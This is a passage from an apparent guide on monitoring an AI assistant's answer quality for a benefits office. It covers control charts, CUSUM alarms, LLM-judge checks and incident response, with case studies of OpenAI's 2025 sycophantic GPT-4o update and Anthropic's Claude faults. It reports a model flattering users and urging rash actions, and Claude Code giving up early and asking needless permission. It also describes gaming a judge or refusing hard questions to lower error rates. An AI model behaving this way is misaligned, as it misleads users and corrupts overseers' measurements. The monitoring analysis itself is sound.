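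Few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond basic error rates and response times, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). One reason may be that engineers often build the dashboard last, from whatever the logs contain, a habit that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) criticises. If the office's log does not record the language of each question, the dashboard cannot show whether the assistant does badly in Turkish. The office should therefore decide, before the assistant goes live, what it wants the dashboard to show.

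### What the screen shows

Each week, officers who do not work on the review queue mark 500 drafts chosen at random from all 20,000, whether or not the judge flagged them. One week's screen might look like this (all figures invented, with 95% intervals in brackets):

| Measure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 4.6% (3.1% to 6.8%) | 23 of 500 sampled drafts |
| Wrong drafts that reached claimants | 2.0% (1.1% to 3.6%) | 10 of the same 500 |
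| Omissions | 7 | The same 500 |
| Serious errors, last four weeks | 8 | 2,000 sampled drafts |
| Abstentions | 6.2% | All 20,000 drafts |
| Wrong drafts on appeals, last four weeks | 9.5% (6.2% to 14.4%) | 19 of 200 |
| Wrong drafts in English, last four weeks | 3.7% (2.9% to 4.7%) | 67 of 1,800 |
| Wrong drafts in other languages, last four weeks | 11% (7.4% to 16.1%) | 22 of 200 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught, last four weeks | 70% (60% to 78%) | 70 of 100 |
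| Review backlog | 140 drafts, the oldest two days old | Review queue |
| Changes this week | Tuesday: new housing pages in the handbook. Thursday: new instructions for the judge | Change log |

The intervals stop a manager from treating 4.6% as a rise from the usual 4%. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that people who monitor AI systems mostly ignore this kind of uncertainty. The backlog shows when reviewers are likely to start hurrying. The change log should cover the model, its instructions, the handbook, the search software and the judge, and the error chart should mark the date of each change.

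Breaking results down by group helps to locate a fault. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends recording patient demographics alongside an AI model's performance, because they can reveal local causes of a decline. Recording personal details also creates a privacy problem. Workshop participants wanted to know whether a system's users were, for example, children or doctors, and Rao and colleagues note that this is difficult to find out without collecting identifying information. The office could record the language and topic of a question without putting the claimant's name in the monitoring data.

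An organisation that runs many assistants on one model could organise its dashboards by capability, such as summarising. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes this because a weakness in one capability may affect every task that relies on it, though it acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of capabilities. The benefits office has only one assistant, so it can organise its screen by topic.

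### A control chart for the error rate

The error rate in the sample will vary from week to week even if the assistant stays the same. A control chart plots the weekly rate against two limits that show how far chance would normally move it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) calls this ordinary fluctuation "common-cause" variation. An unexpected change in the system produces "special-cause" variation, which an alarm is meant to detect.

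If each of n sampled drafts has a probability p of being wrong, the number of wrong drafts has a variance of np(1 − p). The square root of this is the standard deviation of the number, and dividing that by n gives the standard deviation of the share that is wrong, √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual control limits lie three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side of the baseline:

limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

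With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.88 percentage points, so the limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%. The alarm therefore sounds when officers find 34 or more wrong drafts, or six or fewer. If the true rate stays at 4%, the upper limit gives a false alarm about once every nine years.

A limit that gives so few false alarms is slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the true rate rises to 6%, officers will find an average of 30 wrong drafts a week, which is below the limit, and they will find 34 or more in only about one week in four. The average wait for an alarm is four weeks, and there is a one-in-ten chance of no alarm after eight. In those four weeks, the assistant will produce about 1,600 more wrong drafts than usual, and about 700 of them will get past the judge and the reviewers. A rise to 8% is much easier to detect, because officers will then find 34 or more wrong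 drafts in about six weeks out of seven.

The baseline has to come from a period when the system was stable. Woodall, writing on control charts in health care, separates the analysis of past data, which sets the baseline, from the monitoring that follows. If the benefits office based its limits on a single week in which officers happened to find 5.2% of drafts wrong, the upper limit would be 8.2%, and the chart would almost never detect a rise to 6%. Twenty stable weeks of data would fix the baseline to within about 0.4 percentage points. Some changes in the error rate are predictable, such as those caused by a rush of difficult questions each April. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting such effects and charting the difference between the observed and expected figures.

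Control limits show what is normal, which may not be acceptable. An assistant that is wrong 4% of the time every week will stay inside its limits indefinitely. The office needs a separate line at the highest error rate it will tolerate, but there is no standard figure for this. Rao and colleagues list baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

The office could chart a more precise estimate by adding the errors found in the review queue to an estimate of those the judge missed. But the combined figure falls when reviewers become careless. It would be about 3.0% if they caught 70% of flagged errors but 2.4% if they caught only 50%, and the assistant would seem to have improved. The separate sample of 500 is less precise, but lapses in the review queue do not affect it.

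### Detecting smaller rises

The ordinary control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores the evidence in a run of slightly bad weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds that evidence up. As *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains, each outcome receives a score that reflects how much more probable it would be at a specified bad rate than at the normal one. For a normal rate of 4% and a bad rate of 6%, the scores are

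wrong draft: ln(0.06/0.04) = +0.405

right draft: ln(0.94/0.96) = −0.021

A week with x wrong drafts therefore adds 0.405x − 0.021(500 − x), which equals about 0.427 × (x − 24.7). After dividing by 0.427 and rounding, the office can keep the running total in a spreadsheet. Each week it adds the number of wrong drafts, subtracts 25, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The office could set the alarm to sound when the total exceeds 10.

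Suppose officers find 26, 31, 24 and 30 wrong drafts in four successive weeks. The total becomes 1, 7, 6 and 11, and the alarm sounds in the fourth week. None of these counts would have crossed the limit of 34 on the ordinary chart.

Another remedy is to add rules to the ordinary chart. Common ones raise an alarm when two out of three successive points lie more than two sigma from the baseline, or when eight in a row lie on the same side of it. The office can also mark more drafts. These are approximate results for upward alarms, with three minutes of marking per draft:

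| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average wait to detect 6% | Hours of marking a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart, 500 drafts | 9 years | 4.0 weeks | 25 |
| The same chart with both extra rules | 4 years | 2.7 weeks | 25 |
| CUSUM, 500 drafts | 12 years | 2.9 weeks | 25 |
| Three-sigma chart, 2,000 drafts | 10 years | 1.1 weeks | 100 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the ordinary chart and detects the rise sooner, without extra marking. Only the larger sample usually detects the rise within a week, but it takes four times as many hours to mark.

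In medical studies, the CUSUM also detected changes sooner than the ordinary chart, though the size of the advantage varied. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, set four kinds of chart to give similar numbers of false alarms. When a complication rate rose from 1% to 3%, the ordinary chart with extra rules needed about 600 patients to detect the rise, and the CUSUM needed 320. Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, simulated a medical practice whose rate of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. The ordinary chart took 23 quarters to raise an alarm, while two versions of the CUSUM each took about seven.

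The exponentially weighted moving average, which averages all results so far but gives recent ones more weight, was the fastest method in that simulation, at 5.5 quarters. Neuburger and colleagues found it slightly slower than the CUSUM. The simulated practice had only 26 relevant patients a quarter, which helps explain the long delays. An office with 500 marked drafts a week should expect a smaller difference between the methods.

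Inadomi and colleagues considered the ordinary chart the easiest to read and the CUSUM the hardest, because a CUSUM total does not correspond to any error rate. They inspected the charts themselves and did not test readers. The benefits office could display the ordinary chart, run the CUSUM in the background, and show a plain message when the CUSUM raises an alarm.

Serious errors are too rare for a weekly percentage to mean much. With 0.4% of drafts seriously wrong, officers will find about two a week. Benneyan (2008) suggests charting the number of cases, or the time, between rare events instead. For the office, the average gap would be 250 marked drafts. But Neuburger and colleagues found that this kind of chart could not detect a rise when they set it to give as few false alarms as the other charts, though it was useful for confirming a fall. The office should use a CUSUM to watch for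 a rise in serious errors, and should investigate every serious error whatever the chart shows.

### Too many charts

A manager who finds one chart useful may ask for a separate chart for every topic, language and type of error. Each added chart produces more false alarms. With two-sided three-sigma limits, a chart like the office's gives a false alarm in about 0.24% of weeks. Forty such charts, if independent, will together give one about every ten weeks. If someone narrows the limits to two sigma to make the charts more sensitive, the rate on each chart rises to about 5%, and the office will investigate about two false alarms every week.

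Splitting up the sample also makes each chart less sensitive. If only 50 of the week's 500 drafts concern a topic with a normal error rate of 4%, the upper limit on that topic's chart is 12.3%. Even if the true error rate tripled to 12%, the measured rate would cross the limit in only about two weeks out of five. Combining four weeks of results helps, as does marking extra drafts on important topics.

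More frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If officers mark 100 drafts each working day instead of 500 at the end of the week, they will detect a rise to 6% after about 13 working days, a week sooner than with the weekly chart. But they will have a false alarm about every 29 weeks instead of every nine years. Neuburger and colleagues found the same trade-off. At a normal event rate of 1%, cutting each reporting period from 200 patients to 30 reduced the average number of patients needed to detect a rise to 3%, from 600 to 150. It also reduced the average number of patients between false alarms from 14,400 to 840.

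The benefits office could reserve alarms for a few measures, such as the overall error rate, serious errors and the reviewers' catch rate. Managers can look at the other charts when an alarm sounds. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017) point out in *The Use of Control Charts by Lay-people and Hospital decision-makers* that where to set the limits depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm a missed rise would do. A false alarm about appeals wastes an officer's morning, but a missed rise in errors about appeals could mean that claimants lose their right to appeal.

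### Finding out what changed

The error rate can rise even if the assistant has not become worse, because the questions may have become harder or the people and software that mark the answers may have changed. Similarly, a standard CUSUM chart of surgical deaths can raise an alarm only because a surgeon has started to treat sicker patients. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* describes charts that adjust for each patient's risk before the operation.

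The benefits office can make a similar adjustment by topic. In the earlier example, hard questions normally make up 20% of the total, and the error rate is 12% on hard questions and 2% on easy ones. Suppose officers find 30 wrong drafts in a sample of 500, or 6%. If the sample contains 200 hard questions with 24 errors and 300 easy ones with six, the error rate within each group is unchanged. Weighting these rates by the normal mix gives 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%, the usual overall rate, so the rise to 6% comes entirely from the larger share of hard questions.

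Suppose instead that the sample has the normal 100 hard questions, with 16 errors, and 400 easy ones, with 14. The total is again 30, but the weighted rate is now 6%, so errors have become more common within the groups. In both cases claimants face more errors than before. The office should therefore display the unadjusted rate and use the weighted one only to find the cause.

A fixed set of questions can help distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in what claimants ask. The office runs the same 200 questions every morning and compares the answers with reference answers. If performance falls by more than the usual daily variation, the cause cannot be a change in claimants' questions, and an engineer should look at recent changes to the model, its instructions, the handbook or the search software. This also works when a supplier changes a model without telling its customers. But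 if the law changes and nobody updates the handbook or the reference answers, the assistant will keep passing the test with answers that are now wrong.

The office can check the judge by having it regrade 500 stored answers with the same handbook passages. Since the answers haven't changed, any change in the verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation must come from the judge or its instructions. If it flagged 40 answers in January and flags 60 in March, a rise in the live flag rate is weak evidence that the assistant has got worse. To see whether officers have also become stricter, a supervisor can mix some old answers, without the original verdicts, into the officers' weekly sample.

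These checks produce different patterns:

| Cause | Fixed questions | Officers' error rate, weighted by topic | Judge's verdicts on old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant got worse | Worse | Higher | Same |
| More questions on hard topics | Same | Same | Same |
| Harder questions within a topic | Same | Higher | Same |
| A new rule missing from the handbook and the reference answers | Same | Higher | Same |
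| The judge changed | Same, if officers mark them | Same | Different |

Harder questions and a missing rule produce the same pattern, so an officer still has to read the incorrect drafts. Several causes can occur together. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which lists possible causes on branches leading to the fall in performance, so that investigators do not stop at the first plausible one. They also recommend that the monitoring team track planned policy changes. The benefits office could ask its policy staff for a calendar of new rules and should avoid changing the assistant and the judge in the same week.

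Some warning signs do not need labels. Software can count questions by topic, language and length every day, long before officers mark the answers. But a change in the questions does not show that the answers have become worse, so it should prompt officers to mark more drafts but should not trigger a quality alarm.

### What users notice

Claimants and officers produce signals of their own, usually at little cost to the office:

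| Signal | Who gives it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Claimants who choose to respond | A pleasant wrong answer may score well |
| Complaints | Mostly people who are unhappy and know how to complain | An error may take weeks to come to light |
| Rephrased questions | Claimants who stay in the conversation | People also rephrase after a correct but confusing answer |
| Edits to drafts | Reviewers | Many edits concern style, and reviewers leave errors they do not notice |

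People who respond are not typical users. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others may find reporting too much trouble or not know they can. A benefits office should worry most about people who struggle with forms or the language, since they may be the least likely to report a bad answer and the worst affected by it.

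Even users who do respond often cannot recognise an error. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) compared students' ratings of AI feedback on physics problems with experts' judgments. The experts judged the feedback correct in 51 of 64 cases, but only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. In a comparison of 36 cases, students gave correct feedback an average of 4.3 out of 5 for correctness and incorrect feedback 4.0. Nine incorrect cases are too few to rule out a real difference, but ratings this similar would be of little use for finding errors. Claimants are in a similar position, because they ask the assistant about rules they do not know.

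The number of complaints can hide a large rise in wrong answers. Suppose 5% of claimants who receive a wrong answer complain, as do 0.5% of those who receive a right one, perhaps because they dislike the rule. If the office sends 352 wrong answers a week, it will receive about 114 complaints, of which only 18 concern real errors. If the number of wrong answers doubles, complaints will rise to about 130, an increase that chance could easily produce.

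The office can still learn things from users' comments that it cannot learn from its LLM judge. For example, a claimant who writes "the form you mentioned no longer exists" may have found an error that the assistant made and the judge missed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the targeted problem less often, but an LLM judge preferred them in most settings. An office that relied on such a judge might conclude that user feedback made its answers worse.

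An officer should therefore read complaints and repeated questions for leads, and check each against the handbook and the law. The office should not use the number of complaints or repeated questions as an error rate. If it wants to know how claimants fared, it could contact a random sample a month later, when more of them will know whether the advice was right.

### Numbers that mislead

On the invented screen, the assistant is wrong on 11% of questions in languages other than English, but these are only a tenth of all questions. If their error rate had recently risen from 4% to 11%, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.7 points, and people watching the main chart would probably miss it for months. Adding more English questions would lower the overall error rate without improving the answers in other languages. The screen should show the groups with the highest error rates and the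 number of marked drafts behind each figure, since a group with only five can easily have a 40% error rate by chance.

Labels can mislead more than averages. The judge passes 92% of drafts in a normal week, and a software supplier might display this as "accuracy: 92%", although 96% of the drafts are right. In the earlier case where an outdated handbook page doubled the errors and the judge missed all the new ones, this "accuracy" would have risen to 92.2% while the true share of right drafts fell to 92%. The label "share of drafts the judge passed" is clumsier but avoids this confusion. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends recalibrating AI judges periodically, and the dashboard could show the date of the last check.

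Arrows showing the change from last week cause needless worry. If the true error rate stays at 4% and each weekly sample contains 500 outputs, the measured rates for two successive weeks will differ by at least one percentage point nearly half the time. A manager who demands an explanation for each red arrow will often be asking staff to explain random variation.

Staff may also start trying to improve the metric instead of the drafts. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. If the office rewards engineers for a low flag rate, they can adjust the assistant's wording until the judge flags fewer drafts, without correcting any facts. If it rewards a low error rate, they can make the assistant decline every hard question, which would cut errors from 4% to 1.6%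 of drafts but leave a fifth of claimants without an answer. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. Response times and flag counts are collected automatically, while finding omissions takes an officer's time, so a dashboard can easily fill up with the less important measures.

Showing errors beside abstentions makes such tricks easier to spot. The people who mark the weekly sample should also report to someone other than the manager whose performance it measures.

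### How people read the charts

Evidence on how people use dashboards for generative AI is scarce, but hospitals have used control charts for years. Schmidtke and colleagues showed performance charts with and without control limits to students and hospital staff. The limits helped people identify unusual results but were much less helpful in deciding whether to investigate.

Schmidtke and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Marshall and colleagues in which hospital board members saw death rates either as ranked tables or as charts with control limits. Across three sets of data, members with the charts recommended an average of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 investigations, compared with 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 for those with the tables. Members with the charts reacted less to chance, although fewer investigations are better only if people still investigate the real problems. There is weaker evidence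 that charts improve outcomes. In another trial, hospital wards that received control charts of their infections reduced infections more than other wards did, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because staff on different wards shared what they learned.

Neuburger and colleagues cite a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards, of which only 6% included limits to show the role of chance. Training may increase the use of control charts. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, found that their use was 17 percentage points higher in hospitals that had received training, with a 95% interval of 6 to 27. The study was observational, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap, and using charts more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

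Managers may not know what to do from a well-designed screen alone, so the benefits office can write the decision next to the limit in advance, for example "34 or more wrong drafts: the duty manager opens an investigation the same day." A manager who sees 35 can then follow the instruction without having to decide whether the number is bad enough.

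## Responding when quality falls

After an alarm, the benefits office's duty manager must find out whether the rise in errors is real, protect claimants in the meantime and get the fault fixed. The office must also correct the wrong answers it has already sent. The office's figures are still invented, but the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three real failures.

### Confirming the alarm

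The sample that prompted an investigation tends to overstate the error rate, because the office investigates only the weeks with high counts, and part of a high count is usually bad luck. Officers should therefore mark a fresh sample, perhaps 300 drafts from the last two days, which takes 15 hours. If the error rate is still 4%, they can expect to find about 12 wrong drafts. They will find 18 or more about 90% of the time if the rate has doubled to 8%, but only about 6% of the time if it is still 4%.

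It would therefore be reasonable to declare an incident at a count of 18. Quality may still have fallen if the count is lower, because a rise to 6% would produce a count of 18 or more only about half the time. If the count is close to 18, officers should mark more drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, since the judge may be what changed. They should also record the topic and type of each error.

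Wrong answers keep going out while a fall in quality is being confirmed. If the error rate is 8% and the judge and reviewers perform as before, about 140 wrong answers reach claimants each working day, twice the usual number. If the first sample contains several serious errors on one topic, the manager should hold answers on that topic without waiting for the officers to finish marking.

### Limiting the harm

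The manager has four main options:

| Measure | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | The fault came with a recent change to the model, instructions or software | It does not correct an outdated handbook page |
| Stop answering on one topic | Errors cluster on that topic | Officers must answer those questions themselves |
| Send every draft to a reviewer | The fault affects few drafts | Reviewing all topics takes 1,000 hours a week |
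| Switch the assistant off | Errors are serious and nobody knows where they come from | 20,000 questions a week need another route |

The office cannot send everything to review because it has only about 80 hours of reviewing time a week. That is enough to cover a single topic such as appeals, and reviewers would still miss some errors. Restoring the previous version is often quicker, and the manager can order it before anyone understands the fault. Engineers should keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, or they may never find the cause.

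The office can restore an old version only if it has saved the instructions, search settings and handbook that went with it, and if the supplier still offers the old model. Staff should rehearse and time the rollback before a problem occurs. They also need to prepare a separate off switch for each topic, a message that refers claimants with urgent deadlines to an officer, and a list of people who can help with the extra work.

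A reviewer can already hold back answers on a topic for a few hours. The duty manager needs the authority to restore an earlier version or stop the whole assistant without asking the project's leaders, and someone must have that authority whenever the assistant is sending answers. If the manager needs proof before stopping the assistant, the order will usually come too late, so the office should accept that some stops will be unnecessary. Restarting the assistant should require approval from a second person who has seen the results of a fresh sample and is not responsible for the project's deadlines.

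### Finding the cause and repairing the damage

The change log and the fixed daily questions narrow the search for the cause. Engineers can then rerun the failed questions on copies of the assistant, removing a different recent change from each copy. They should run each question several times.

Suppose a change to the handbook search made the assistant tell some claimants they had 60 days to appeal when they had 30. The change was live for nine working days, during which the assistant answered 1,800 questions about appeals. A text search finds "60 days" in 240 of the answers. Officers read all 240, starting with the claimants whose 30 days will run out first. They also read a random 200 of the other 1,560, in case the assistant wrote "two months" instead.

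Each affected claimant should receive a message that identifies the wrong sentence, gives the correct deadline and explains what to do if it has passed. Managers have to decide beforehand whether to accept late appeals. They should put a notice on the website before the full investigation is complete. Some people who received correct answers will check them unnecessarily, but that takes only a few minutes, while someone who relies on the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal.

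Finally, the office adds the failed questions to its tests, with several wordings of each. Engineers should run the new tests on both the faulty version and the repaired one. If the faulty version passes, the tests would not have prevented the incident.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks failed to catch this.

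The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it liked it.

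The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even this fairly quick response left many people exposed to the new version for several days.

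Employees have described a clearer warning than OpenAI has. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that users of the version known internally as HH were more likely to return daily, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, adds that the team warned against releasing it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

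The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than its testers' doubts (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, and blocking a release over any doubt might stop many good ones. A better rule would be to run a specific test whenever a tester has doubts. OpenAI could have written prompts in which a user states a false belief or a rash plan, then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

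OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

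### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's failures in the summer of 2025 were harder to detect because they affected only some requests. Users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes:

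| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from 4 September |
| A wrong setting disrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback, complete on 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in other software | 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks from 4 September |

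The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

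A fault like this would barely move the benefits office's overall error rate. If 0.8% of drafts came from a server that doubled their error rate to 8%, the overall rate would rise from 4% to 4.03%. Even if 16% of drafts came from that server, the rate would be only 4.6%, which officers could not reliably distinguish from 4% with a weekly sample of 500. To detect the fault, they would need to mark a separate sample from each server. An office that buys access to a model usually cannot see which server handled a request, so it depends on the supplier to make this comparison.

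The third fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024, when they found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. They took it out in August, when they rewrote the code to remove what they thought was the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That fault depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

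Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The benefits office can prepare for this conflict between privacy and investigation by deciding in advance who may open claimants' records during an incident and which personal details the software should hide.

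Rolling back a change for one model did not protect the others. According to an early Anthropic notice quoted by Willison, Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours before a rollback on 28 August. The corrupted output continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic rolled back the change behind the third fault on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but did not do so on Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing users' reports. It never reproduced that fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

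Users could learn that something had gone wrong before Anthropic published its full account on 17 September. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice, public by 9 September, that gave dates for the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems. However, both the notice and the later account came from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check its figures for the share of requests affected.

The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

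### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traced the decline to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

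On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much Claude reasons before it answers, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions that engineers used for testing. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

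On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final response. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the line caused a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

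Some users had found strong evidence of a decline before Anthropic explained it. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 session files. TechRadar reports that cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day afterwards. The timing fits the change on 4 March, but Laurenzo also reported that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February, before any of the three changes.

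Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed that finding on the forum Hacker News. He said a new display setting kept reasoning out of the stored files, which had probably affected the analysis. He also defended the lower reasoning setting as a "sweet spot" for most users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo described closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims.

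Other evidence was weaker. On 12 April, the testing group BridgeMind announced that the model Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination benchmark. VentureBeat reports that the first run used six tasks and the second 30, and that the score on the six shared tasks fell by only 2.2 points. None of the three faults was active at the time of the announcement, according to Anthropic's dates. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives too little detail to judge the method.

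Anthropic's early replies made matters worse. On 11 April, a day after the company fixed the memory bug, one of its engineers wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence for the strongest complaints. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had answered questions by pointing to a six-week-old post about changing the reasoning setting. The article also mentioned that users might have grown used to the product and become more critical, which may explain some complaints but cannot explain a bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

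Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Nolan reports that users felt the company had blamed them for its own failures. LeadDev argues that developers need information during an incident as well as an explanation weeks later. Anthropic had been investigating reports since early March, so it could at least have announced the investigation prominently and listed its recent changes. On 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits. This compensated them for some of the wasted use but did not fix faulty code they had already accepted.

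Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, examine the effect of individual lines, and release risky changes gradually. It also said more of its staff would use the same version as customers. InfoQ reports one user's unconfirmed claim that the instructions to be brief were still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. An office can easily avoid such doubts by inspecting the live instructions after a rollback.

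### What would have caught the faults sooner

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first change to last repair | 5 days | About 6 weeks | Almost 7 weeks |
| What internal tests showed | Good results, and users liked the update | No clear decline | A small loss from the lower reasoning setting and none from the prompt line |
| Who noticed first | Expert testers, before release | Users | Users |
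| What might have detected the fault | A test of whether the model agrees with false beliefs or rash plans | Separate results for each type of server, and a check for unexpected characters | A test with idle sessions, and a larger test of the prompt line |

A larger test would have helped most with the prompt line. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. A test with 100 tasks would usually miss the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, or about 870 if both versions attempt the same tasks and get different results on only a tenth of them.

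More data of the same kind would not have helped OpenAI, because users liked the sycophantic model. A larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. Similarly, thousands of short coding tasks would not have revealed Claude Code's memory bug if none of them left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic's tests did detect a loss of quality from the lower reasoning setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

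Claimants cannot test an answer the way programmers can test code, so the benefits office cannot rely on its users to notice a fall in quality, as Anthropic's users did. Benefits officers have to take the place of those expert users by reading whole conversations and trying the assistant in unusual ways before each release.

Overlapping faults also make a successful repair look like a failure. In 2025, all three of Anthropic's faults were active from 26 August to 2 September. In 2026, when Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on 7 April, the memory bug remained active for three more days, so some users would have seen little improvement. Suppose two faults in the benefits office each add two percentage points to the error rate, raising it from 4% to 8%. If engineers repair one, the rate falls only to 6%, and they might conclude that the repair failed and undo it. They should judge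 each repair by the answers the fault affected, and keep the incident open until a new sample of all drafts shows that the overall rate has returned to normal.

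## What monitoring can and cannot assure

After the benefits office repairs a fault, an ombudsman may ask whether claimants can now rely on the assistant. The ombudsman needs a claim about how the assistant will perform, detailed enough for an outsider to test. Reporting that 4% of last week's drafts were wrong isn't enough, because that figure only measures past drafts.

### The parts of an assurance claim

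An assurance claim states the failure, its maximum rate, the conditions of use, the confidence and who checked. The office's figures are still invented:

| Part | "Errors were 4% last week" | An assurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | "Errors", with no definition | An answer sent to a claimant that is wrong under the office's written rule |
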